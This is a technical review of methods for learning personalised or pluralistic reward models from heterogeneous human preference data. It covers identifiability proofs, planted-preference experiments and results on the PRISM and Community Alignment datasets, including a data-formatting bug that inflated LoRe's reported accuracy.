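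An exact solution requires much more data, because every type must give a choice on every pair. One can then train only on the pairs where all types agree. If one type prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 4, both pick A 1.3% of the time and both pick B 26.4% of the time, a ratio of 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 3, which is the number of types times the average gap of 1.5 in favour of B. In general, multiplying the types' choice probabilities adds their reward gaps, so unanimous choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on the average reward.

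Keeping only the unanimous pairs discards 72% of the data in this example. With ten types who are all indifferent, only one pair in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for methods like DPO that train the language model directly, any loss function that converges on the right answer with more than three types must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

They tested the unanimity method on the language model Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO-trained model's agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of discarding pairs on which the types disagree. They recommend fitting a reward model for each type,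 averaging the rewards and using the result to relabel the data. Personal reward models are therefore useful even to a developer who wants to release one model for everybody, but fitting them requires knowing which choices came from the same person or type.

### Hidden types and rankings of three

A developer might still hope to discover the types from the pooled choices. A Bradley-Terry mixture with H types assumes that

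P(a beats b) = ω₁σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + ω_Hσ(r_H(a) − r_H(b))

where ω₁ to ω_H are the shares of the types and r₁ to r_H their rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, cite six papers on identifying and fitting such mixtures, which they call "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Determining the types requires at least as many rates as unknowns. With n answers, two types have n − 1 free scores each and one unknown share, for a total of 2n − 1 unknowns. Four answers give seven unknowns but only six rates, so many different mixtures fit the same data. Five answers give nine unknowns and ten rates, so the rates could in principle determine the types.

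Even so, no number of answers can reveal a population split evenly between two types with exactly opposite rewards, because their choices cancel and every rate is 50%. Camps that disagree about response length produce the same data as camps that disagree about politics. A proof of identifiability can therefore at best cover almost all mixtures, and the exceptions include an evenly polarised population, which a developer would particularly want to detect. If the split is instead 51% to 49%, every rate is still within one percentage point of 50%, so learning anything about the camps takes a great many comparisons.

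Preference datasets for language models rarely have enough choices per prompt to estimate all ten pairwise choice rates among five answers. Methods such as MiCRo, which fits several reward models without annotator identities, therefore have to rely on each type of annotator behaving similarly across prompts. Combining prompts this way adds information, but two equally common types with opposite preferences still cancel out on every prompt.

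Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, conclude that comparisons of two answers are not enough in general to identify hidden types, and that rankings of three are needed. In the three-answer example, rankings would show the share of each of the six orders directly. Asking only for the best of the three would still reveal whether b is nobody's favourite or the favourite of a third of the people. Some developers have already collected rankings without using them this way. For example, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors' rankings into pairs, but their training loss did not use the fact that one person had produced all the pairs in a ranking.

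Chidambaram and colleagues also adapt DPO to hidden types through expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit mixtures. Each type has its own language model. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given the annotator's choices and the current models.
2. Retrain each type's model with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type, and update the shares of the types.

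Suppose two types are equally common, and a person makes a choice that has a probability of 0.9 under the first type's model and 0.2 under the second's. The probability that the person belongs to the first type is then 82%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 95%. With only one pairwise choice per person, the procedure still runs, but many mixtures fit the data, and which one it returns depends on the starting values. Shirali and colleagues object that the method is complicated, has no guarantees, and needs further assumptions to identify the types.

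### Strength of preference and hidden ties

People can also agree on which answer is better and differ only in how sure they are. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) adapts DPO to model this difference. Ordinary DPO multiplies every reward gap by the same number β. MixDPO draws β from a distribution, whose shape it learns during training, and averages the resulting choice probabilities, all without needing annotator identities.

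Anonymous data can contain information about this spread if people compare several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a is one unit better than b, b is one unit better than c, and β is 3 for half of the people and 0.3 for the other half. Then a beats b 76% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single β fitted to these two rates would predict that a beats c 91% of the time, but the actual rate is 82%, because people with the lower β still often choose c. When each prompt has only two answers, there is no third rate to compare with the prediction, and the estimated spread depends on how the network generalises between prompts.

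Since β is always positive, MixDPO gives everyone the same ranking. It cannot represent the sixty people who firmly prefer A and the forty who firmly prefer B, and would model all one hundred as leaning towards A with varying confidence. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences and not in their direction, but they still use the variance of β to measure how diverse a dataset's preferences are. This variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which researchers designed to capture diverse values.

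That pattern is plausible but has more than one explanation. If 80% of people always rank the answers a, b, c and 20% always rank them c, b, a, all three rates are 80%. This flattens the curve even more than differences in strength do, and MixDPO would fit it with a large variance in β. Careless answers can have a similar effect. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not assume that its fitted scale, a comparable quantity, recovers annotation noise.

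MixDPO had a mixed effect on what the language model writes. Imai and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge how often each trained model beat a version without preference training. On PRISM, the small model Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of the time with DPO and 62.3% with the better of two versions of MixDPO. On Anthropic HH, it won 69.3% of the time with DPO and 58.2% with that same version of MixDPO. MixDPO also learns the average of β, while DPO kept it at 0.1, so these comparisons alone do not show that the spread of β caused the gains.

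Forced choices can also hide that a person has no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers annotators who must pick an answer and who choose at random, with equal odds, when they have no preference. A rate of 50% could then come from a crowd of people who waver, two camps with firm preferences, or a population in which nobody has a preference. In the earlier 60 to 40 split, up to 80% of the votes could be random, with the other 20% reflecting real preferences for A.

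Saravanan and colleagues prove that two additions to the data resolve this ambiguity. The first is to ask some people the same question twice. If people are split into firm camps of 60% and 40%, two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time, while one person asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone wavers in the same way, both rates of disagreement are 48%. The difference between the two rates equals half of the persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance between people in average response. The second addition is an option to abstain, which shows directly how many people have no preference. Neither addition can replace the other, because people with no preference who toss a coin give inconsistent answers, just as people who waver do.

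The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent once their type is known. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Guaranteeing the right diagnosis with 95% confidence also takes a lot of data, about 9,000 repeated pairs for a single question under the settings of the main simulation. The simulation needed no more than 64, along with 512 ordinary choices, but even that is far more than most preference datasets have for any one pair of answers.

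Statistical models that allow ties are much older than language models. Fang and colleagues cite one from 1967 and another, by Davidson, from 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) includes a version of DPO based on Davidson's model, with three possible outcomes per comparison. Such methods can use ties only if annotators could report them.

### Steering behaviour with anonymous feedback

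*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that adapts behaviour to individual users after training on anonymous choices, which seems to conflict with the impossibility results. The experiments used simulated driving and robot tasks, where people compare recordings of behaviour, called trajectories.

P3L first trains a network, without using any preferences, to turn each trajectory into an embedding. For every comparison, it subtracts the embedding of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may want more speed and another less. A new user answers some questions, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict the answers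 well. The weighted sum of directions defines a linear reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that controls the robot or car, to maximise it.

P3L avoids the impossibility results because it assumes that everyone's reward is roughly linear in the embedding and collects several answers from each new user (30 in the test with new kinds of users). These answers are linked to the same person, so they are not anonymous in the relevant sense. P3L also never estimates how common each preference is or the average reward, neither of which can be determined from anonymous choices.

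The anonymous preferences contribute very little to P3L. Reversing a choice changes the sign of a difference between embeddings but leaves it on the same line. The choices can therefore affect the principal components only through the average difference, which the analysis normally subtracts. If every rate is 50%, this average is zero, and the components depend entirely on which trajectories the dataset contains. P3L can work well if people's tastes differ along the directions in which the trajectories vary most, but anonymous choices cannot show whether they do.

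In a simulated reaching task, the anonymous version predicted 93.5% of users' held-out choices, about as many as a version that knew who had made each choice in training. In a simulated kitchen, where each user wanted a robot to perform one of four tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72.2% of choices, compared with 78.4% for the version with identities. But the robot performed the task the user wanted only 4.6% of the time with the anonymous version, compared with 66.1% with the other.

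## Experiments with preferences planted by the researchers

The proofs describe the model with the lowest training loss, which a real training run may not find. Researchers can check whether training finds it by planting preferences, which means generating choices from a rule they chose. They then know the right answer for every pair, which nobody knows for real annotators, so they can attribute any failure to the method or its training. Success shows that the method can recover that kind of disagreement, but it isn't evidence that real people disagree in that way.

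Researchers who plant preferences also decide how much a personal model can gain. Suppose two groups disagree on a share q of all pairs, the larger group contains a share m of the people, and nobody makes mistakes. The best universal reward sides with the larger group wherever the two disagree, so its accuracy is

1 − q(1 − m)

A perfect personal model gets every pair right, so it can gain at most q(1 − m). This limit is 50 percentage points for two equal groups that disagree about everything, and 5 points if they disagree on one pair in ten. The gain in a planted test therefore depends heavily on the q and m that the researchers chose.

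### Simulated ideal points

The simplest planted tests use no text. Chen and colleagues drew items and typical ideal points, called prototypes, at random. They made each simulated user a blend of the prototypes and had each user always choose the nearer item under a hidden distance rule. They fitted a simplified version of PAL-A to the choices. Using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 7 points. In a test with five prototypes, the model needed about 40 comparisons from a new user to predict their choices about as well as those of seen users. A blend of five prototypes has four free weights, so this is about ten comparisons per weight.

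In another version, each user's ideal point was exactly one of three prototypes in a plane. Accuracy was 72.2% with one fitted prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. This gain of 19 points is much larger than the gain with blended users. Blends lie closer to the middle than the prototypes do, so a single average ideal point suits them better, though the simulations differ in other ways too. When K was too small, at two, PAL put one fitted prototype near a true one and the other roughly midway between the remaining two, where there were no simulated users.

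Canal and colleagues simulated ten users comparing 100 items, each with ten features. The users made mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model implies. Only one direction in the feature space affected their choices, so the metric had rank one and every user's v = −2Mu was a multiple of the same vector. The most accurate method used this shared direction by penalising solutions in which the metric and the users' vectors together span many directions. A method that penalised the metric and the users' vectors separately was nearly as accurate, and one that sought a low-rank metric without aligning the users' vectors with it did worse. Fitting a separate metric for each user did so poorly that Canal and colleagues left it out of their plots of how well each method recovered the metric and ideal points.

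These results support the argument for sharing a metric, at least when people do share one. However, Canal and colleagues tuned each method's settings using the true metric and ideal points, which a developer would not have. They did this to compare the methods at their best, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the accuracy of any one of them.

### Long and short summaries

The best-known test of PAL on planted preferences uses real text and real annotator identities but invented choices. The dataset comes from Li, Lipton and Leqi, who introduced personalised DPO (P-DPO) in 2024. They took the ten workers who had supplied the most comparisons in the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues, and replaced the workers' choices so that a majority always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. The dataset has 20,969 training comparisons, about 2,100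 per worker.

To test new users, Chen and colleagues selected 31 other workers with at least 100 comparisons each. They randomly assigned 70% of these workers to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled the workers' choices to match. PAL had two prototypes and received ten choices from each new user.

| Model | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
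| P-DPO, one profile per person | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 52.9% | 50.1% |

Personal parameters clearly help for seen users. With a single prototype, PAL-B-Large learns a universal reward, and it reached only 60.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO. Adding a second prototype raised this by 33 percentage points. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the language model, data and training procedure are the same in both cases.

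Chen and colleagues emphasise PAL-B-Large's 36-point lead over P-DPO on unseen users, but P-DPO gives every new user the same general profile, while PAL uses ten of each new user's choices. On seen users, for whom both methods have personal data, PAL-B-Large leads by only 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between its runs. Most of the 36-point lead therefore probably comes from having any personal data at all. A fairer comparison would have used the same ten choices to fit a P-DPO profile for each new user.

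Ten choices are also more than this task requires. Since length alone decides every choice, one choice between summaries of different lengths reveals a person's group. A rule that predicts the same length preference for every other pair would make no mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the other methods with only two choices per new user. Increasing the number of choices from 10 to 100 raised the accuracy of PAL-B-Large only from 91.6% to 92.0%, so its remaining errors come from the shared part of the model rather than from uncertainty about which length each person prefers.

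The other versions of PAL did much worse on new users. PAL-A-Large and PAL-B-Tiny were only a few points more accurate than always predicting the longer summary, which would be right about 70% of the time if the 31 workers contributed equally to the test. Even with 100 choices per person, PAL-A-Large reached only 74.4% on new users, compared with 90.0% on seen users. A model can therefore fit the people in its training data well and still be unable to place new people from the same two groups.

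Ordinary DPO and P-DPO score 55%, below the 70% of this simple rule, possibly because the figures describe different people. Chen and colleagues took the seen-user figures for both methods from the paper by Li, Lipton and Leqi. If the unseen-user figures also come from that paper, they may not refer to the 31 relabelled workers.

### Tinted images and personas

Chen and colleagues also planted preferences in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two images that a model generated from the same prompt. The original annotators agreed so much that one prototype was enough, so the researchers built a new dataset, Pick-a-Filter, by dividing 234 users into two equal groups, one that likes blue tints and one that likes red tints. They trained PAL-B-Tiny on 116,031 comparisons and tested it on 3,693 others from users who appeared in the training data. When every pair contained a tinted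 image, PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices and a universal reward predicted 75.4%.

The way they added the tints explains both numbers. They kept each person's original choice and coloured the images to fit it. In half of the tinted pairs, they gave the chosen image the tint that the person's group likes, and in the other half they gave the rejected image the tint that the group dislikes. A blue image is therefore always chosen in one group and always rejected in the other. Colour is almost no use to a universal reward, which has to rely on the content of the images, and PAL-B-Tiny with one prototype is right about 71% of the time on the original, untinted images. A model that is given the person's group can predict the choice from the colour in every tinted pair.

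Chen and colleagues interpret the share of tinted pairs as a measure of how much each group likes its colour. But whenever a tint appears, it agrees with the choice, so a larger share only means that colour predicts the choice in more pairs. Nobody in the dataset prefers a good image in the wrong colour to a bad one in the right colour. The experiment shows that PAL can connect a person with a colour, but it does not test whether PAL can learn how someone weighs colour against content.

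For a test with more than two groups, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that do not. They chose between two and six personas, such as an interest in art or an interest in mathematics, and created 10,000 simulated users for each. Each user said yes to statements that fit their persona and no to all others. As the number of prototypes approached the true number of personas, accuracy on seen users rose towards 100%, as long as each user had answered enough questions. New users needed to answer more questions when the model had more prototypes, because there were more weights to fit.

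The large amount of data makes this test easier than it sounds. With four personas and 1,000 answers per user, the simulated users give 40 million answers to about 4,000 statements. PAL can learn each persona's answer to a statement from thousands of identical users, so it only has to work out which persona each user has. The personas are also designed to be mutually exclusive, so a simulated art lover rejects every statement that expresses an interest in mathematics, whereas many real people like both.

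### Tests of VPL and LoRe

VPL, which computes a latent code from a person's past choices, did well in its designers' own tests with planted preferences. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) created a small dataset called Pets, in which two simulated users rank four kinds of animal. The users agree on the best and the worst but disagree about the order of the middle two. On pairs where they disagree, VPL predicted 100% of the choices and a universal reward predicted 63.3%. On the full dataset, which includes the pairs where they agree, VPL again predicted 100%, and the universal reward 94.9%.

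Both versions have the same users, so the gain falls from 37 points to 5 only because the second version includes pairs they agree on. The formula at the start of this section gives nearly the same result. Four animals form six pairs, and the users disagree about one of them. If every pair is equally common, and the universal reward is right on 63.3% of the choices for that pair and all the choices for the other five, its accuracy is 93.9%.

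Poddar and colleagues also built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response on several attributes. With two users, one always chooses the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two agree, so a universal reward can do no better than guess if both users supply equally many choices. It predicted 49.8% of the choices correctly, and VPL predicted 74.8%. With four users, one for each attribute, the universal reward predicted 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. The gain thus shrank from 25 points to 8 with only four users. Some of the four users agree on many of the remaining pairs, so one often can't tell from a choice which user made it.

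Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data because large, realistic datasets with diverse users did not yet exist. They also assume that a new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed set, as in a survey. They suggest that future methods should learn from ordinary conversation instead.

The researchers also tested VPL on simulated robots. In one task, an agent must move through a maze to the goal that a particular user prefers. An agent trained on a universal reward, which averaged the users' preferences, went to the wrong goal. An agent trained on VPL's rewards did almost as well as one given the user's goal from the start. When VPL chose the questions that would reveal the most about the user, the agent needed half as many answers to perform equally well.

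Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on a harder planted problem, with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users. They used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each simulated user scores responses by a weighted average of the ten rewards and chooses between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Seen users made 45 choices each and unseen users made nine. They also varied how diverse the users were. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight is on one reward model. The table gives the accuracy for unseen users.

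| Model | Very diverse | Moderately diverse | Near uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reward | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

Even in the most diverse setting, the universal reward predicted 86.4% of choices correctly, because the ten reward models usually rank two very different responses the same way. LoRe eliminated about half of the remaining errors, but VPL and PAL eliminated almost none, even though the researchers had planted disagreement in the data. In the moderately diverse setting, VPL predicted 93.9% of seen users' choices but did worse than the universal reward on new users.

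Bose and colleagues conclude that VPL and PAL do not scale to large numbers of users. This is doubtful for PAL, which worked with tens of thousands of users in the Persona test. Other differences between the two tests seem more important than the number of users. For example, the PersonalLLM users each made far fewer choices and agreed with one another on most pairs. The PersonalLLM test also suits LoRe unusually well, because the simulated users' rewards have exactly the form that LoRe assumes. PAL, VPL and LoRe each did best in the test that their own designers had built, so these results do not establish which would do best on preferences that nobody designed.

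### When a few choices are enough

The number of choices needed to place a person depends on how many groups there are and how often they disagree. If people make no errors and every question divides the remaining groups evenly, each choice rules out half of them, so two groups require one choice and ten require at least four. If two groups disagree on only one pair in ten, a person must answer 22 random questions for a 90% chance that at least one reveals their group. The Reddit test needs so few choices because its two groups disagree on nearly every pair.

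Errors increase the number of choices needed to identify a person's group, but not by much when the groups are opposed. Suppose two groups disagree on every pair, and each person picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time. One choice then points to the right group 75% of the time, the majority of five choices 90% of the time, and the majority of nine 95% of the time. The results of Poddar and colleagues fit this pattern. When they reversed a quarter of the choices that VPL used to place new users, VPL still beat the universal reward, and it did better with more choices per person. It did no better than the universal reward when they reversed half, because the choices then carried no information.

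The embedding must also capture the difference between the groups. Summary length is easy to measure by counting words, yet in the Reddit test PAL-A-Tiny predicted only 52.9% of the seen users' choices with a frozen embedding from the language model OPT-350M. Accuracy rose to 73.0% when Chen and colleagues replaced OPT-350M with DistilBERT, a small model that they expected to give better sentence embeddings. When they also trained the language model, accuracy was 90.0% with OPT-350M and 91.8% with DistilBERT. All four results used the same groups and choices. If a frozen embedding can fail to capture a preference for long summaries, it can probably miss subtler preferences too, and asking the user more questions would not reveal them.

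Tests with planted preferences also serve as controls for experiments on real people. If a personal model brings no improvement on real annotators, either their stable differences are too small or the model cannot detect them. Eldagla and colleagues first confirmed that their model could detect strongly conflicting tastes in simulated users, which makes it less likely that the model would miss differences of that size in real annotators.

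## Tests on the choices of real annotators

Researchers who create synthetic preferences choose how much people differ. With real annotators the amount is unknown, so researchers usually investigate it by measuring reward accuracy on held-out choices. If a personal model predicts a person's choices better than a universal reward does, people must differ in ways that persist from one choice to the next. If it does no better, there are several possible reasons, and much of the work is in distinguishing them.

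### Forty-eight people and 37 colours

The colour study by Canal and colleagues is about as favourable to personal models as human data can be. Each colour has only three features, and which of two colours is nicer is a matter of taste. Each of the 48 respondents judged all 666 pairs in both orders, giving 1,332 answers per person and 63,936 in total. Stiennon and colleagues collected about the same number of comparisons for their entire summarization project.

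Canal and colleagues trained on up to 300 answers from each person, tested on the other 1,032, and repeated this with 30 random splits. They gave every person an ideal point and varied the metric. A learned metric shared by everyone predicted choices markedly better than Euclidean distance. People's preferences did not follow Euclidean distance even though the designers of the colour space had arranged it so that equal distances look equally different. Lightness dominated the learned metric, which agrees with the findings of the researchers who collected the data.

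Once each person had answered more than about 20 questions, fitting a separate metric to each person did better still. A rule fitted only to a person's own answers then predicted their other answers better than one fitted partly to other people's, so these 48 people differed in stable ways. But Canal and colleagues did not include a universal reward with one ideal point for everybody, so the study does not measure how much accuracy the personal ideal points add. The training and test data also overlap, because each pair occurs in both orders and more than a fifth of the test answers repeat a training pair in reverse. This probably matters little, since even the model with separate metrics has only nine numbers per person, too few to memorise 300 answers.

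With nine unknowns and 300 answers, there are about 33 answers for each unknown. But in datasets of chatbot responses, the embedding has thousands of dimensions and many people make fewer than 20 choices.

### Images that people judge alike

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic without altering the annotators' choices or the images. The baseline was PickScore, which has 986 million parameters. PAL-B-Tiny trains 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image-and-text network called CLIP-H. Training therefore takes less computation, but a developer still has to run CLIP-H to obtain the embeddings.

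PickScore's developers trained it on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and 58% of the test pairs in the second version overlap with the first version's training and validation data, so the full second test set does not allow a fair comparison. On the 7,804 pairs that do not overlap, PAL predicted 70.5% of choices correctly and PickScore 68.0%, but that PAL model had trained on the larger second version. When Chen and colleagues trained PAL on the first version, it reached 70.0%, a lead of 2 percentage points over PickScore. On the first version's own test set, PickScore was slightly ahead, with 71.9% against 71.1%.

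None of these results is evidence that people's tastes in images differ. Chen and colleagues note that PAL beats the previous best even with one prototype, when it uses the same reward for everyone. The gain must then come from the way PAL scores images or from its training. They attribute the lack of evidence for differing tastes to the data. Many preference datasets come with a strict rubric, and annotators who follow it report what the rubric's author considers good, not what they like. They add that some projects monitor their labelers' performance, and that a small fraction of people often supply a disproportionate share of the choices.

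It is plausible that rubrics hide differences between people. If they do, personal models should do better on data from people who were free to follow their own opinions.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two large datasets come closer to this. Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, with feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The participants held conversations, many of them about values, with several language models and rated the responses. Community Alignment, by Lily Hong Zhang, Milli and colleagues, has 15,000 participants from five countries. Both datasets record which person made each choice, so researchers can model each person's preferences.

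The datasets differ greatly in how much each person contributed. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, counts 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 each. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language participants with at least 50 usable pairs and drew 200 of them at random. Their median was 225 pairs. These participants were unusually active, but they provide far more data per person for fitting a personal model than PRISM does.

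Participants in PRISM held their own conversations, so the prompts that different people judged do not systematically overlap. A personal model therefore has to infer disagreement between two participants from their choices on different prompts, rather than from pairs that both of them judged.

### Personal models retrained on PRISM

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, retrained several personal models on PRISM, all from the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained on 1,232 people, with about 22 choices each, and then placed 139 new people, who had about 14 choices each. To save computation, they used only one test pair per new person in their main comparison. An appendix gives the accuracy on all test pairs.

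| Model | One test pair per person | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal reward, scored at the last token | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Universal reward, averaged over tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Separate small network per person | 52.8% | 49.7% |

The first column exaggerates the differences. It covers 139 test pairs, so the universal reward's lead over PReF is five pairs, and each figure has a sampling error of roughly 4 points. Those pairs also seem to have been easier than the rest, since every model did better on them. On all the pairs, the universal reward leads PReF and PAL by about 2 points.

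Other experiments support the lower figure for the universal reward. *PEBS* used a much larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, and its pooled reward predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 new PRISM participants. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population reward to frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model, and it predicted 63.3% of held-out PRISM choices.

Whether a personal model beats a universal reward depends on which universal reward it is compared with. The two in the table differ only in how the network scores a response. One takes the score from the last token (a word or part of a word), and the other averages scores over all tokens. Their results on the full test set differ by 5 points, which is more than the gap between the better version and PReF, PAL, VPL or the alternating version of LoRe. If the averaged version were the only one tested, most personal models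 would appear to improve on a universal reward.

Rezk and colleagues ran the same methods on the Reddit summaries with planted length preferences, which helps to rule out faulty code as the cause. PAL predicted 87.0% of choices and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the universal reward, so these two implementations can detect large differences between people. VPL and PReF stayed below the universal reward even on the planted data, with 68.7% and 65.3%, so their results on PRISM are weaker evidence about people. For PRISM, Rezk and colleagues changed little in the training settings from the summaries except the number of factors or prototypes. Personal models have more settings to get wrong than a universal reward, so better tuning might have closed a gap of 2 points, but it is less likely to have produced a large gain.

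Separate small networks, each trained only on one new person's few choices, did no better than guessing (last row of the table), which shows why the models share parameters across people.

### Earlier results on PRISM

PReF and LoRe both looked much better on PRISM in the papers that introduced them, and in both cases the difference is due to the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM with simulated choices instead of the participants' own. PReF gets its starting values from a table in which many people have judged the same pairs of responses, and PRISM has no such overlap. They therefore gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a description of each simulated person and had it choose on that person's behalf. Rezk and colleagues found that the resulting dataset has 1,809 response pairs with exactly 50 simulated judges each, or 90,450 choices in all. PReF did well on this version of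 PRISM, but this is another test on planted preferences and doesn't show how well PReF predicts the choices of the people Kirk and colleagues recruited.

The real table is of little use for PReF's first step. If no two people judged the same pair and missing entries count as zero, the rows have no filled entries in common, so no row resembles any other. Each component of the singular value decomposition then represents a single person, starting with whoever made the most choices. This gives training almost no help in finding the factors.

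LoRe's published scores on real annotators were too high because of a fault in the code that prepared the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored the preferred response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could predict nearly every choice, even in the test data, by giving lower scores to responses with brackets. When they formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model from which LoRe takes its embeddings. They also corrected a fault in the penalty meant to keep LoRe's factors close to that reward model's scoring weights. The code had loaded numbers from an inner layer instead.

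According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the formatting fault affected the published numbers. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of how the code prepares the data. The correction does not change the method, and neither group re-examined LoRe's results on PersonalLLM's simulated users.

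### Removing the personal part

Comparing PAL with a universal reward does not isolate the effect of personal parameters, because the two models also differ in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem with Reward Basis Decomposition, in which they can set every personal deviation to zero after training and leave everything else unchanged.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the full fitted model predicted about 67%. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs, so the whole 3-point gain came from the population weights. LoRe, fitted to the same corrected data, predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, 3 points below the existing reward model. It had largely memorised the training data.

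Suppose the annotators formed two equal groups that disagreed on one pair in ten, and that on those pairs each person made their own group's usual choice three times in four. A universal reward would predict half of the choices on those pairs correctly, and a perfect personal model would predict three quarters. Overall accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, which is more than ten times the variation between runs. If Community Alignment contains groups like these, the model did not detect them.

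Eldagla and colleagues checked two obvious reasons for such a failure. The penalty on the deviations might have been too strong, but the personal part added nothing at any strength they tried, even when they removed the penalty. The typical participant might have made too few choices, but the personal part also did not improve results for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 people with at least 250.

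Personal weights also did not help with new people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 participants, froze the shared parameters, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60. The population reward alone predicted 66.6% of the newcomers' choices. Adapting it to 5 choices per person gave 65.4%, to 10 choices 65.5%, to 25 choices 66.3% and to 50 choices 66.1%. Adaptation lowered accuracy in every case, but only by about as much as accuracy varied between runs, so it may be harmless.

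Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls with planted preferences to check that the method could have found a difference. For the first, they invented 60 people, each with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, mostly about style, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. For the second, they altered PRISM's real embeddings. They chose one direction in the embedding space, erased any existing preference along it, and planted a new one that was positive for half of the people and negative for the other half, with only 15 pairs per person.

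| Data | One reward for everybody | Each person's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 invented people | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM embeddings, two opposed groups planted | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| PRISM embeddings, nothing planted | 57.3% | 54.2% |

Among the invented people, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices 40 points better, on average, than a reward fitted to somebody else. Among the real annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

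The controls show that the method can detect some personal differences, but the planted differences were large. In the PRISM control, the weaker of the two signals was half as long as a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. The embedding has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical difference extends only 1/64 of its length along a random direction, and the planted signal was about 32 times that. Eldagla and colleagues also tested a signal eight times stronger, but nothing weaker. The signal also lay along a straight line in the embedding space, which is the kind of taste their model assumes.

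They limit their conclusion to what the method can recover with this embedding, type of model and amount of data, and they say that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Even among the invented people, the method matched only about half to their own planted tastes rather than someone else's.

### Why the personal part adds so little

People may agree more than critics of universal rewards suppose. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two random halves and fitted a population reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices within 0.2 points of that half's own reward. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because two random halves of a divided population contain the same mixture of camps. The test with a stranger's reward is better evidence because it compares individuals.

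Agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the universal rewards predict only about 64% of choices on PRISM and between 67% and 71% on Community Alignment. If people agreed and chose carefully, a good universal reward should predict far more of them. The remaining choices must depend on careless or changeable judgement, or on qualities of the text or personal tastes that the models don't capture. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM annotators often gave quite different ratings to the same material, and even a personal model cannot predict choices that a person would not repeat.

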